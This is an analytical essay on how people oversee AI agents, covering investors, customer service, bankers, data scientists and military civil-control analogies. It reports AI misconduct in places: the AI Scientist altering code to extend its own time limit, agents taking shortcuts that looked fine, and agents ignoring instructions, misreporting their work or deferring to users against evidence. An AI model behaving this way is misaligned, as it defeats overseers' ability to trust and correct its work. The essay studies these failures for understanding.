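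This second finding may partly repeat the first. An investor who asks for three versions and buys the last has passed over two earlier versions, which were better on average. Her purchase would count as a poor choice even if all the damage came from her requests for changes.

Less financially sophisticated investors did worse when they named stocks, but sophisticated investors did not, perhaps because they named a stock only when they knew something about it. Sending more messages or choosing which portfolio to buy hurt sophisticated investors' results as much as everyone else's. Overall, the two groups had broadly similar results.

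### Whether the messages caused the loss

People who send an AI adviser many messages may be more excitable investors, or more interested in risky stocks, and might have ended up with riskier portfolios even if they had written less. Comparing each investor's first and last portfolios answers part of this objection, because the investor is the same in both. But it can't rule out that she revealed what she wanted only gradually. Someone might open with "build me a portfolio" and then explain that she is young, can wait 30 years and would like something bolder. The later portfolio would then be riskier because she had asked for that, and a lower score would not mean that it served her goals less well.

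But a taste for risk does little to justify a low Sharpe ratio. An investor who wants more risk can usually move money from her savings account into the same diversified portfolio, which raises her risk and expected return in the same proportion and leaves the ratio unchanged. If she has already invested everything and can't or won't borrow, she needs riskier stocks. She would still want a higher return in exchange, and on average these investors didn't get one.

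Two quarters are too short to establish whether they could have expected one. A portfolio with a yearly standard deviation of 17.5% has a half-yearly one of about 12.4%, so an extra percentage point of expected return would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Adding more portfolios helps less than it normally would, because customers received all of them within five months and the same market then moved them up or down together. The market was also unusually good. *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment* (2026), which tests AI methods of picking stocks, puts the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at about 2.09 from November 2023 to April 2024. Results from this period may not carry over to a worse market.

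Some of the bad habits may also come from the AI. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected daily stock recommendations from several language models and found that the models recommended undiversified portfolios that leaned towards recent winners. The models picked stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies got. If the adviser's tool had the same tendencies, a longer conversation may have given them more chances to affect the portfolio. Researchers could test this by sending the tool requests that contain no guidance, such as "give me another version", and checking whether the later portfolios still get worse.

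The records support the claim that portfolios got riskier as investors said more, and the investors' requests were probably one reason. The records don't establish how much of the 2.1% per message an investor could have avoided by keeping quiet. Exchange-traded funds, which hold hundreds of stocks, were an easy alternative even to the portfolios as recommended. Compared with five major funds, those portfolios ranked in the middle after two quarters, did worse over shorter periods, and were more volatile throughout.

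### Gains from AI that people can overrule

Like the hundred business owners with their tax returns, investors can make some of an AI's work worse and still do better than they would without it. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors on a wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. She had the investors' questions, the assistant's answers and the trades that followed. Because investors adopted the assistant at different times, she could compare changes in adopters' portfolios with changes in the portfolios of those who had not yet adopted it.

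Adopting the assistant shifted investors towards index funds and away from individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they gave up by diversifying too little fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points among those with the least diversified portfolios. These investors kept full control of their money. Both this result and that of Moss and colleagues can be right, because Baldinger compares people who have an AI with people who don't, whereas Moss and colleagues compare more interference with less. An investor whose interference worsens an AI adviser's portfolio may still end up better diversified than before.

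The closest thing to a comparison with full automation comes from France. TSE's *Do robots make us better investors?* (2025) describes research by the economists Milo Bianchi and Marie Brière on a robo-adviser, a program that recommends how to divide savings among investments. They followed about 38,000 savers from 2016 to 2021. More than 18,000 subscribed, and the rest looked into the service and declined. When a subscriber's portfolio had drifted from its target, the program sent an alert, and the subscriber could accept, adapt or ignore its proposal.

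Subscribers earned significantly higher returns. Bianchi and Brière also simulated the program making every adjustment itself, instead of leaving the final say to savers, and found that this would have done only marginally better.

The difference from the American investors probably comes from what each group could change. The French savers received a finished proposal, and those who acted on an alert typically followed it, so they could do harm mainly by not acting. The Americans could rewrite the proposal as often as they liked by typing a sentence. The French program also recommended adjustments towards long-term goals, which leaves less room for hunches about a favourite company. But savers became much less likely to follow its alerts when share prices were falling, which is when disciplined adjustments matter most. Having the final say might have cost them more if the period had included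 a longer slump.

The way someone asks for advice also matters. IBTimes UK's *AI Gives Better Financial Advice Than Expected, Researchers Say* describes a simulation in which MIT and Stanford researchers ran decades of financial choices through models including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. People with more financial literacy or more experience of AI would have accumulated up to 6% more wealth near retirement than first-time users. Men's questions tended to mention strategy and growth, while women's more often mentioned family and pay, and the models recommended more stocks to the men. By age 60, women would have had about $50,000 less. These are projections, not records of anyone's savings, but in the simulation users could end up with less money without giving a wrong instruction.

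### Taking over from a customer-service agent

An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly assigned customer-service workers to oversee an AI agent. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats that 647 workers handled in August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace. From mid-August, 302 of the workers supervised the agent on routine chats and answered the rest themselves, while the other 345 answered all their chats themselves.

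The agent identified the customer's problem, asked questions and carried out a solution from the standard procedures that the human workers also followed. Only about 6% of chats were routine enough for the agent. One program monitored those chats for requests beyond the agent's abilities, and another for signs of frustration. When either raised an alarm, the worker took over and finished the chat alone. A worker could also step in before any alarm.

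Compared with routine chats that people handled from start to finish, the supervised ones were about 15% shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. There was no significant change in how many customers came back about the same problem within seven days. The results varied a great deal with how the chat went:

| What happened | Share of supervised chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back | Average rating |
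|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker took over after a technical alarm | 44.1% | +21% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Worker took over after an emotional alarm | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over before any alarm | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −48% | no significant change | −0.86 |

The lengths here differ from those in the paper because the paper reports differences in logarithms as percentages. Its 64.6% reduction for chats without a takeover, for example, corresponds to a reduction of about 48%.

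Every row compares supervised chats with fully human service, so none shows how the agent would have done if nobody could step in. A technical alarm meant that the agent had met a request it couldn't handle. It would presumably have done badly if left alone, and the workers brought these chats up to the standard of human service, though this took some extra time. Oversight seems to have helped here, but Alibaba would have had to ignore some alarms to find out how much.

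The poor results after emotional alarms are harder to interpret, because Alibaba randomised who supervised the agent but not which chats the supervisors took over. Wang and colleagues therefore paired each supervised chat with one that a person had handled alone, matching them on the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's record, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded. The paired chats were alike at the start, but a chat entered the emotional group only if the customer later became frustrated or sceptical, and its human-handled partner did not have to meet that condition. The comparison is therefore between chats that had already gone wrong and ordinary ones, so the ratings would be lower even if the takeovers did some good.

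Workers who took over after an emotional alarm sent 8.9 messages on average, compared with 10.0 after a technical alarm, and took the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 57%. They replied slightly more slowly and didn't write longer messages, so they were probably not thinking harder. In Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, gives two reasons: angry customers are hard to win back, and workers know this, so they put in less effort.

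Wang and colleagues conclude that timing matters. Emotional alarms tended to go off late in a chat, after frustration had built up, while technical alarms and the workers' own takeovers came much earlier. Relative to matched human chats, customers came back less often after chats that workers joined on their own initiative than after chats they joined because of an emotional alarm. That gap is too large to put down to chance. The gap in ratings, between −0.52 and −0.93, is less certain. Only about a sixth of customers left a rating, and the paper's standard errors imply that a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The workers' own takeovers also involved both technical and emotional problems, some of which may have been easier to fix.

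The workers in this experiment knew the job. They had been doing it for about a year on average, and until that month they had handled the same kinds of chats themselves. The experiment therefore shows that a competent overseer can fail by stepping in too late, not that ignorance does harm. A non-expert may be more likely to step in late, because she often can't recognise a mistake until it has visible consequences. The picture framer should manage well enough when an agent answers her customers, because she knows what an unhappy customer sounds like. If an agent prepares her tax return, she might not notice a mistake until the tax authority writes to her.

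Chats in which nobody intervened also received low ratings, although customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the agent talked. Whether that is a worse result depends on what Alibaba wants from the service. A company that cared mainly about solving problems quickly might prefer its agent unassisted.

Supervising the agent also made the workers' other chats slightly faster and raised those chats' ratings by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. Across all chats, service was about 3% faster, with no significant change in ratings.

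### A banker's final say

Alibaba's customers dealt directly with the agent. A professional who stands between an AI and a client can change both the advice and how the client responds to it. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) separated these two effects in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a study at one of Germany's largest savings banks. The bank was considering offering its customers a new kind of investment, a share in personal loans to other people.

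In the first stage, a machine-learning model produced advice on the loans, and the bank's advisers saw it and had the final say. They changed the type of advice significantly, but its average quality stayed the same. In terms of the override formula, their corrections and their errors roughly cancelled out.

In the second stage, the researchers approached customers in the bank's branches and gave them money to invest. Each customer made a first decision, received advice and then made a final decision. One randomly chosen group received the model's advice. A second group received advice the bankers had edited, and knew it came from a banker and an AI. A third received the same edited advice, but with a label that mentioned only the banker.

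Customers followed the edited advice more closely than the model's, especially for riskier loans, and ended up better off. They followed it about equally closely whether or not the label mentioned the AI, which suggests that they did not value the combination of a banker's skills with an AI's. A further online experiment pointed to emotional trust, as people felt more comfortable acting on advice when a person had helped produce it.

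An overseer can therefore improve the final result without improving the work. Compared with the agent alone, the bankers did not improve the advice, but they left customers with more money by getting more of them to follow it. The framer gets no such benefit from overseeing her own agent, unless making a few changes is what persuades her to use the return.

The same effect would do harm if the advice were bad. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a human final say reduces clients' aversion to an algorithm's advice "for better or worse". A Canadian experiment in the Behavioural Insights Team's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* (2024) gave people sound or unsound investment suggestions from a human, an AI, or a human using an AI. People advised by a human using an AI deviated from the suggestions 9% less than those advised by a human alone and 6% less than those advised by an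 AI alone. A banker who approves advice she can't judge may make a client trust it more without making it more reliable.

### Professionals who overrule algorithms

The German bankers' changes did no net harm, but Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies often found that people made an AI's work worse. They cite doctors, judges and supply-chain workers who gave an algorithm's advice too little weight, and recruiters who stopped paying attention because the AI was so good. Three older studies measured what happened when experienced people overruled an algorithm in their own line of work. The decisions were real, although the algorithms were simple predictors and not agents.

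Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants by how well they were likely to do, and managers could hire against its recommendation. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with staff who left sooner, even when their pools of applicants were similar. If they had made these exceptions because of something useful they noticed in interviews, their staff should have been better. The researchers conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken. Staying in a job is only one sign of a good hire, but it is an important one for firms whose workers leave quickly.

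A few people do overrule algorithms well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less prone to overreact to striking events.

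Averaging over all the judges would have hidden that minority, and a rule against overrides would have wasted their skill. But a court would have to identify those judges from their past decisions, because nearly all judges have the training and experience that people usually take as grounds for trusting an override. The framer has no such training, but she too uses private information when she corrects the line about her bank loan.

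Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found a similar exception in a field experiment at a car parts retailer, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by about 6% on average. They raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where the tool had little history to learn from, but lowered it for established products. Limiting overrides to the growing products would have kept the benefit and avoided most of the loss.

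Combining human judgement with an AI system's can also make results worse, even when the humans are experts. In *Designing Agentic AI-Based Screening for Portfolio Investment*, adding professional analysts' judgement to two AI systems that screened stocks cut the best Sharpe ratio from 1.09 to 0.11. This was a test on past market data, and each figure is the best of several methods, so much of the drop may be due to chance.

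So expertise alone doesn't make an override good. Most of the successful overrides added something the algorithm lacked. A manager who marks an applicant down for a patchy work history that the test already included is counting the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did.

Professionals also find it hard to learn which of their overrides were mistakes, whereas the merchants could at least check their sales. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have returned for trial, and a manager rarely hears how a rejected applicant did elsewhere.

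## How experts and novices supervise agents at work

The harm non-experts do to an agent's work depends partly on how often they interfere. Recent studies of people using agents at work suggest that novices and many experts mostly let the agent decide.

### Deciding and approving

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company use the same agent on the same task. Five were data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. The participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, a task the firm had given to applicants for data-science jobs. They thought aloud as they worked and answered questions about the result afterwards.

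The task was easy to get wrong because the data did not record which employees had left, so the model needed a substitute. When the researchers gave the agent only the brief, it built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. It might, for example, count everyone who works late and skips meetings as having left, and then use late work and missed meetings to predict who leaves. Such a model can appear to be right more than 90% of the time, but its predictions provide no information about who will actually resign.

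The researchers used a survey of each person's data-science experience, habits and confidence to classify eight people as experts and 12 as novices. The experts were the five data scientists, two of the product managers and one software engineer. Two researchers rated how much of the decision-making the person kept in each session, from H1 (the agent worked autonomously) to H5 (the person was fully involved). They also noted how each person planned, carried out and reviewed the work.

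| | Experts (8) | Novices (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the implementation to the agent | 3 | 10 |
| Gave the agent critical guidance at review | 4 | 0 |
| Produced fully working code and example outputs | 2 | 6 |
| Built a model with the circular flaw | 4 of the 6 who built one | 7 of the 9 who built one |
| Average score for validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average score for understanding the work | 51% | 22% |

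Ma and colleagues summarize this as experts deciding and novices approving. That description fits the novices better than the experts, since three of the eight experts, like five of the novices, pasted in the brief, delegated the work and skimmed the result.

When people led more of the session, the work was less complete but they understood it better. Involvement had a rank correlation of −0.59 with completeness and 0.73 with understanding, on a scale from −1 to 1. One designer sent the agent only two messages, one with the whole brief and a request for a plan, and another asking whether the result met all the requirements. His work was complete, but he scored zero on the questions about it.

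A complete analysis was often of little use. Eleven of the 15 models had the circular flaw, and none of the 11 people responsible noticed it. The less complete results look like degradation because the agent usually produces a complete-looking analysis by itself, but a manager deciding whether to develop the product would be better off with half of a sound analysis. The hands-on sessions may not have produced even that, since the experts scored only slightly higher for validity. The researchers did not score the agent's unaided work on the same scale, so there is no agent-alone baseline. The time limit also made checking harder to fit in, whereas the original job applicants had several days.

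Most of the people who slowed the agent down were experts. Six participants, five of them experts, steered the agent's method themselves, and their work was 27% complete on average. The sixth, a designer, spent the session asking substantive questions about the method. He didn't overrule any sound decisions, but his questions used up the time the agent needed, and he finished with almost nothing built. He later couldn't recall the details.

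Reading the agent's output closely did not make up for a lack of knowledge. One designer said she couldn't really pick out problems but would keep reading, and another tried to read the agent's replies line by line. Both scored 38% for validity.

These novices did little of the meddling that Moss and colleagues found among investors. This may be because an investor can easily have a favourite company, while a designer may have no opinion about how to build a statistical model.

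### Experts who take the agent's side

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published a randomised trial testing how far experts keep their own judgement when working with an agent. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farmers and recommend whether a cooperative should expand it. All had experience in causal inference, which uses data to work out what causes what.

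Each analyst had to make four choices, each between two reasonable methods. For example, they could measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. For each choice, a coin toss decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know about these instructions.

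They sided with the agent in 86% of the decisions. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives rates of 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for how to weight the data, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for which farms to include.

Without any influence from the agent, the figure would have been about 50%, because a coin toss chose the agent's side. To allow for this, suppose the agent's preference settled a share *d* of the choices, and the analysts agreed with it by chance on half of the rest. Then

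*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86

which makes *d* 0.72. The agent's preference therefore settled roughly 72% of the choices. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed.

Since both options were sound, following the agent was not a mistake. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that accepting a sensible argument doesn't mean giving up intellectual independence. That is fair, but many of these analysts would apparently have accepted an argument for the other option too. The choice of method can change the estimate of how well the programme works, so an arbitrary leaning in the model can affect that estimate without anyone making an error that a reviewer could catch. If many research teams use the same model, they may favour the same method, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

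The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. By then, the analysts had their own estimates, and the cooperative had set a threshold for how much productivity should rise. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it did not. TecnoAndroid reports a probability of 0.037 that chance would produce an effect this large, or 0.069 in the main analysis, which adjusted for differences between the analysts. Both tests counted only effects in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would roughly double these probabilities, and neither result would be significant.

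The trial does not measure whether oversight made the agent's work worse. Both options were defensible, so an analyst could not harm the work by overruling the agent or by following it, and the researchers did not compare the results with those of an agent working alone. Six of the 11 analysts who worked without an agent made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who had one, but the 11 had chosen to work that way and had less experience on average. The researchers also deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so experts may defer less in ordinary work.

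The trial did not include non-experts, who might defer even more on choices of method because they have fewer arguments of their own. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always say they didn't know. When an AI suggested an answer, which was always wrong, people became far less likely to say so. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without the AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalizing them for wrong ones made little difference. An AI that was usually right would do less damage, but people might be just as reluctant to say they couldn't judge its answer.

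### Experience with the tool and knowledge of the subject

Someone can use an agent every day for a year and still know little about the work it does. The framer might learn how long her tax agent takes and where it tends to get stuck without learning which expenses are deductible. Anthropic has published figures on Claude Code users' experience with the agent and with the work it does.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have had. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from a user's message until the agent stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

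These figures are compatible because new users tend to approve each action before it happens, so they have less reason to interrupt. The product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may reflect people learning to turn this off. If turns are independent, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn give about a 19% and a 31% chance of at least one interruption in a session of four turns, which is about the typical length. Even experienced users would therefore let most sessions run without interrupting.

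Users interrupted most often to provide missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% came when users changed their requirements. Anthropic did not measure how many of the corrections were right, so we can't tell from these figures whether experienced users are better at intervening or just do it more. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

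Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines users' knowledge of the task in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, whatever their job. An accountant who had never used Python would count as an expert if she could specify exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts had to enforce.

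On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Lawyers and their clients divide decisions in a similar way, with the client choosing the ends and the lawyer the means. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for the other groups.

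These comparisons adjust for the type and value of the work, but they may still exaggerate the benefit of expertise. The model rated users' expertise partly by whether they corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, so an expert whose session went badly could be rated a novice. Nobody ran the same tasks without users, so novices' lower success rate doesn't show that they made the agent worse; they may only have helped it less than experts did.

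Each message from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. This is compatible with the finding that novices hand over more of the work, because a novice may get fewer actions by asking for something small or vague rather than by keeping control. Most of the gap seems to come from other differences between the sessions. After adjusting for these, Anthropic found 9% more actions for each step up the five-point scale, or about 41% more from bottom to top, compared with 140% before adjustment.

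Neither set of figures shows how often people interrupt when they know the tool well but not the subject. These users may have learned to step in more often without learning when they should.

### What overseers cannot see

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, identifies four requirements for an overseer: knowing what the agent can and can't do, observing what it is doing, having real control over it, and intervening in time. Passi and Singh argue that developers concentrate on intervention, by providing pause buttons and requests for approval, and neglect what makes intervention useful. For example, the framer can stop her tax agent at any moment, but she may not know when she should.

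Some of the evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. The scientists there review the agents' results and logs afterwards instead of watching them work. On closer review, they sometimes find that an agent took a shortcut or used misaligned data to produce a result that looked fine. Passi and Singh also describe the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A user who checked only the final result could easily have missed this.

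Ordinary users describe similar problems. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 posts in eight Reddit communities for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories. In 15.4% of the cases, the agent kept running without making progress. In 13.0% it ignored an explicit instruction, in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, and in 10.3% it misreported what it had done. The counts reflect what people on Reddit complain about, mostly in coding, so they don't show how common each failure is.

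Users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests for approval, so Anthropic added a mode in which Claude Code shows its whole plan before it starts. Reviewing one plan is easier than approving dozens of actions, but it works only if the agent sticks to the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that even experienced developers assume the agent will do so.

Mittal and colleagues also showed 73 experienced users of agents short written scenarios of the failures. The failures that participants considered most severe were also those they thought would be hardest to notice. This may be partly because a failure seems more serious if it is likely to go unnoticed. The researchers did not test whether participants would notice the failures in real work.

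One of the categories, agreement bias, describes agents that defer to the user's preferences despite contrary evidence, as the framer's agent might do with her bank loan. Of the 17 participants who assessed this category, 15 said they had experienced it.

Mittal and colleagues define a failure by what the user expected, so we can't tell from their categories whether the user or the agent was right. An agent that ignores an inappropriate instruction counts as failing even if the result is better. For example, the framer might report that her agent disobeyed her, even though disobeying saved her $400.

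Mitchell and colleagues argue that the way companies design agents makes people worse at overseeing them over time. Frequent requests for approval tire users until they stop reading them. Agents also produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can check them. As people do less of the work themselves, they lose both the skills they need to judge it and their sense of what is happening. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

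A non-expert has less skill to lose than an expert, but relying on an agent may keep her from acquiring any. If the framer had used an agent for her bookkeeping since she opened the business, she might never have learned what a wrong entry looks like. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If people approve an agent's work without reading it, developers who train agents on those responses could reinforce bad work.

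The paper is an argument based on earlier research, much of it about other kinds of automation, and does not test how people's oversight of agents changes over months. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users does not necessarily contradict it, because people can stop reading routine requests and still step in when something obviously goes wrong. The more serious question is whether they would notice a failure that wasn't obvious.

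To keep overseers alert, Mitchell and colleagues recommend pausing at important points, rotating supervisors, and having them practice to maintain their skills. But if the agent pauses to ask the framer to think hard about a deduction she doesn't understand, she may change a correct figure as well as catch more errors. The pause would be more useful if the agent asked her for a fact she knows.

### Asking people how they supervise

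People often misjudge how closely they supervise an agent. Before the data-science task, Ma and colleagues asked participants to rate their usual involvement on a five-point scale, and the researchers later rated the sessions on the same scale. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. The novices' average gap was 1.08 points, while the experts' was close to zero. Some of the novices' gap may have arisen because they were describing their usual work, not an unfamiliar task.

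The analysts in Anthropic's trial also underestimated how much the agent influenced their decisions. When they explained their choices, 77% used at least one of its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% said where the arguments had come from. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. According to Obozrevatel, the agent had influenced this group about as much as it had influenced those who acknowledged its leading role.

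People's memory of agent failures is unreliable too. When Mittal and colleagues asked their 73 participants to recall a time when an agent had failed them, only 36 described a specific case that fitted the definition. Their examples covered 14 of the 23 categories, but after reading the scenarios, participants recognised failures from all 23. The failures people most often recalled unprompted were not the ones most people had experienced.

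Interviews are better evidence than logs of why people supervise as they do. A log can show that a designer sent only two messages, but we know only from his comments that he was leaving decisions to the agent because he didn't know enough to make them. A small sample can also establish that something happens, since one expert who overlooks the circular flaw disproves the claim that experts always catch it.

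Establishing how common something is, or how much two groups differ, requires larger samples. Only two of the 20 people in the data-science study showed that they recognised the circular flaw, and both were experts. But even if expertise made no difference, both would be experts about 15% of the time by chance.

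## How overseeing an AI agent differs from military command

Military writers have discussed interference by non-experts for more than 2,000 years. Sun Tzǔ, in *Attack by Stratagem*, the third chapter of the Chinese treatise *The Art of War*, lists three ways in which a ruler can bring misfortune upon his army. In Lionel Giles's translation, they are roughly these:

- He orders the army to advance or retreat, "being ignorant of the fact that it cannot obey". Sun Tzǔ calls this hobbling the army.
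- He governs the army as he would a kingdom, without knowing the conditions in it, which makes the soldiers restless.
- He employs officers "without discrimination" because he doesn't understand that war requires adapting to circumstances, and the soldiers lose confidence.

The same chapter says that a capable general will win if his sovereign does not interfere.

A ruler who orders an impossible advance gives an inappropriate instruction. If his general had already decided to stay put, the ruler also overrides a sound decision. An army that can't advance stays where it is, and the ruler eventually hears about it. But when Zhang and colleagues gave AI models impossible requests, some models did something else without saying so.

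A ruler who governs an army like a kingdom is using a procedure unsuited to the task. The ruler's methods work at court but not in an army, just as the framer's old tax worksheet worked only until Congress raised the limit on a deduction.

Misusing officers doesn't match any of the three routes to harm, because it concerns who gets the job. The framer would make a similar mistake if she gave her taxes to whichever agent wrote her best advertisements. That could harm her more than any override, but it isn't degradation, because that agent would do just as badly without her oversight. The passage about misusing officers may not even be about rulers, since according to Giles's notes to *Attack by Stratagem*, most of the Chinese commentators applied it to officers who fail to adapt.

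The harm also spreads differently. In Sun Tzǔ's account, bad government and bad appointments damage an army's morale, and rival princes attack once it is distrustful. An AI agent has no obvious equivalent of morale. If the framer has overruled it on nine returns, it should prepare the tenth as well as the first, unless it keeps a record of those arguments and adjusts to them.

Sun Tzǔ offers rules without evidence. Giles adds the example of Napoleon, who in his view owed much of his success to having no central authority to hamper him. But Napoleon was head of state for most of his campaigns, so his success suggests an advantage in having one person as both ruler and general, rather than in having a ruler who does not interfere.

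### Officers, civilians and laypeople

Military command includes both officers commanding soldiers and civilian leaders directing generals. An officer has usually trained in the same work as her soldiers. She may not shoot as well as her best marksman, but she knows what a rifle can do and how long it takes to cross a field under fire. A civilian leader may know neither. Abraham Lincoln's military experience before the Civil War was less than three months in the militia in 1832, and he saw no fighting. The framer overseeing her tax agent is much more like Lincoln than like the officer.

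People who apply military ideas to AI agents often think of the user as an officer. *First contact* (2026), a personal blog post, compares the first year of AI coding tools to leading a section, a group of about ten soldiers. It suggests that commanding a platoon, which contains several sections, is a better model for what comes next. The comparison is reasonable for a programmer who could have written the code herself, but not for someone who can't read code.

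The comparison between a layperson overseeing an AI agent and a civilian leader overseeing a general is our inference. So are the detailed comparisons below, unless we name an author.

### Huntington's division of labour

The political scientist Samuel Huntington made the classic case for leaving generals alone in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He wanted an army strong enough to protect a society without threatening it. He proposed a professional officer corps that would serve any legitimate government. In return, civilians would decide what wars were for and leave the fighting to the officers.

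*The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* reduces the argument to the principle that the less competent should defer to the more competent. Officers know more about military means and civilians know more about the state's ends, so each should defer to the other on the subject the other knows better.

Huntington thought that professional standards justified an officer in disobeying a civilian's order if it was "militarily absurd" and had no political implications. His example was Hitler deciding, late in the Second World War, whether battalions in combat should advance or retreat, which is almost exactly what Sun Tzǔ calls hobbling the army. *The Limits of Military Officers' Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* treats disobedience as an extreme response, and protest and resignation as milder ones. When Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld challenged General Eric Shinseki's estimate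 of the force needed to occupy Iraq, Shinseki neither resigned nor sabotaged the plan.

The principle fails when its factual premise is false. A leader can have legitimate authority without understanding what he is deciding, and officers are sometimes better judges of political ends than politicians are. Similarly, the framer usually knows what she wants better than an agent does, but the agent might see before she does that she can't both pay the least possible tax this year and show a bank the highest possible profit.

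Ends and means are also hard to separate in practice. Brooks (2020), in *Paradoxes of Professionalism*, argues that Huntington's model assumes a clear line between political and military activity, and that many modern conflicts don't have one. Her example is President Obama's 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan, in which military leaders pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign but seemed to underplay the political constraints on it and to dismiss options that might have served Obama's overall goal better. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, later said that as a "technician" he had needed more troops to achieve his operational objectives.

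An expert can therefore give advice that suits the task but not the principal. A tax agent might recommend ten hours of record-keeping to save $60. The framer would be right to refuse, even if she knew no tax law.

### The right to be wrong

Peter Feaver, another political scientist, defends civilian control without claiming that civilians know best. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (Feaver and Kohn, 2021), he and the historian Richard Kohn say that civilians have "a right to be wrong" because their authority comes from the voters, who choose them and can remove them. They also say that the boundary between civilian and military matters isn't fixed, and that civilian leaders decide where it lies.

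Eight former US defense secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed this right in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022). They wrote that it applies even when others have warned that a decision is a mistake, and that civilian leaders must take responsibility for the consequences.

Huntington and Feaver disagree about who may decide, but much less about who is likely to be right. Feaver's claim that civilians have a right to be wrong assumes that they sometimes are. An intervention can therefore be legitimate and still make the result worse. For example, the framer is entitled to delete a valid deduction, but doing so costs her $400.

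Feaver and Kohn conclude that the right to be wrong includes the right to hear a workable version of the option one prefers, if only to find out how difficult it would be, and this applies well to AI agents. They say that generals who offer their "best military advice" can sound threatening to civilians, because "best" implies that only one choice is acceptable. A tax agent could avoid implying this by preparing the return both with and without the home-office deduction and stating the cost and risk of each version, so that the framer knows what she would lose by giving up the deduction.

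### Questioning the experts

Eliot Cohen goes further than Feaver, arguing in *Supreme Command* (2002) that close civilian involvement can improve the conduct of a war. He studied four leaders who won: Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion. In PBS NewsHour's *Conversation Supreme Command*, Cohen says that they questioned their generals about everything, including small technical details, but didn't really dictate to them.

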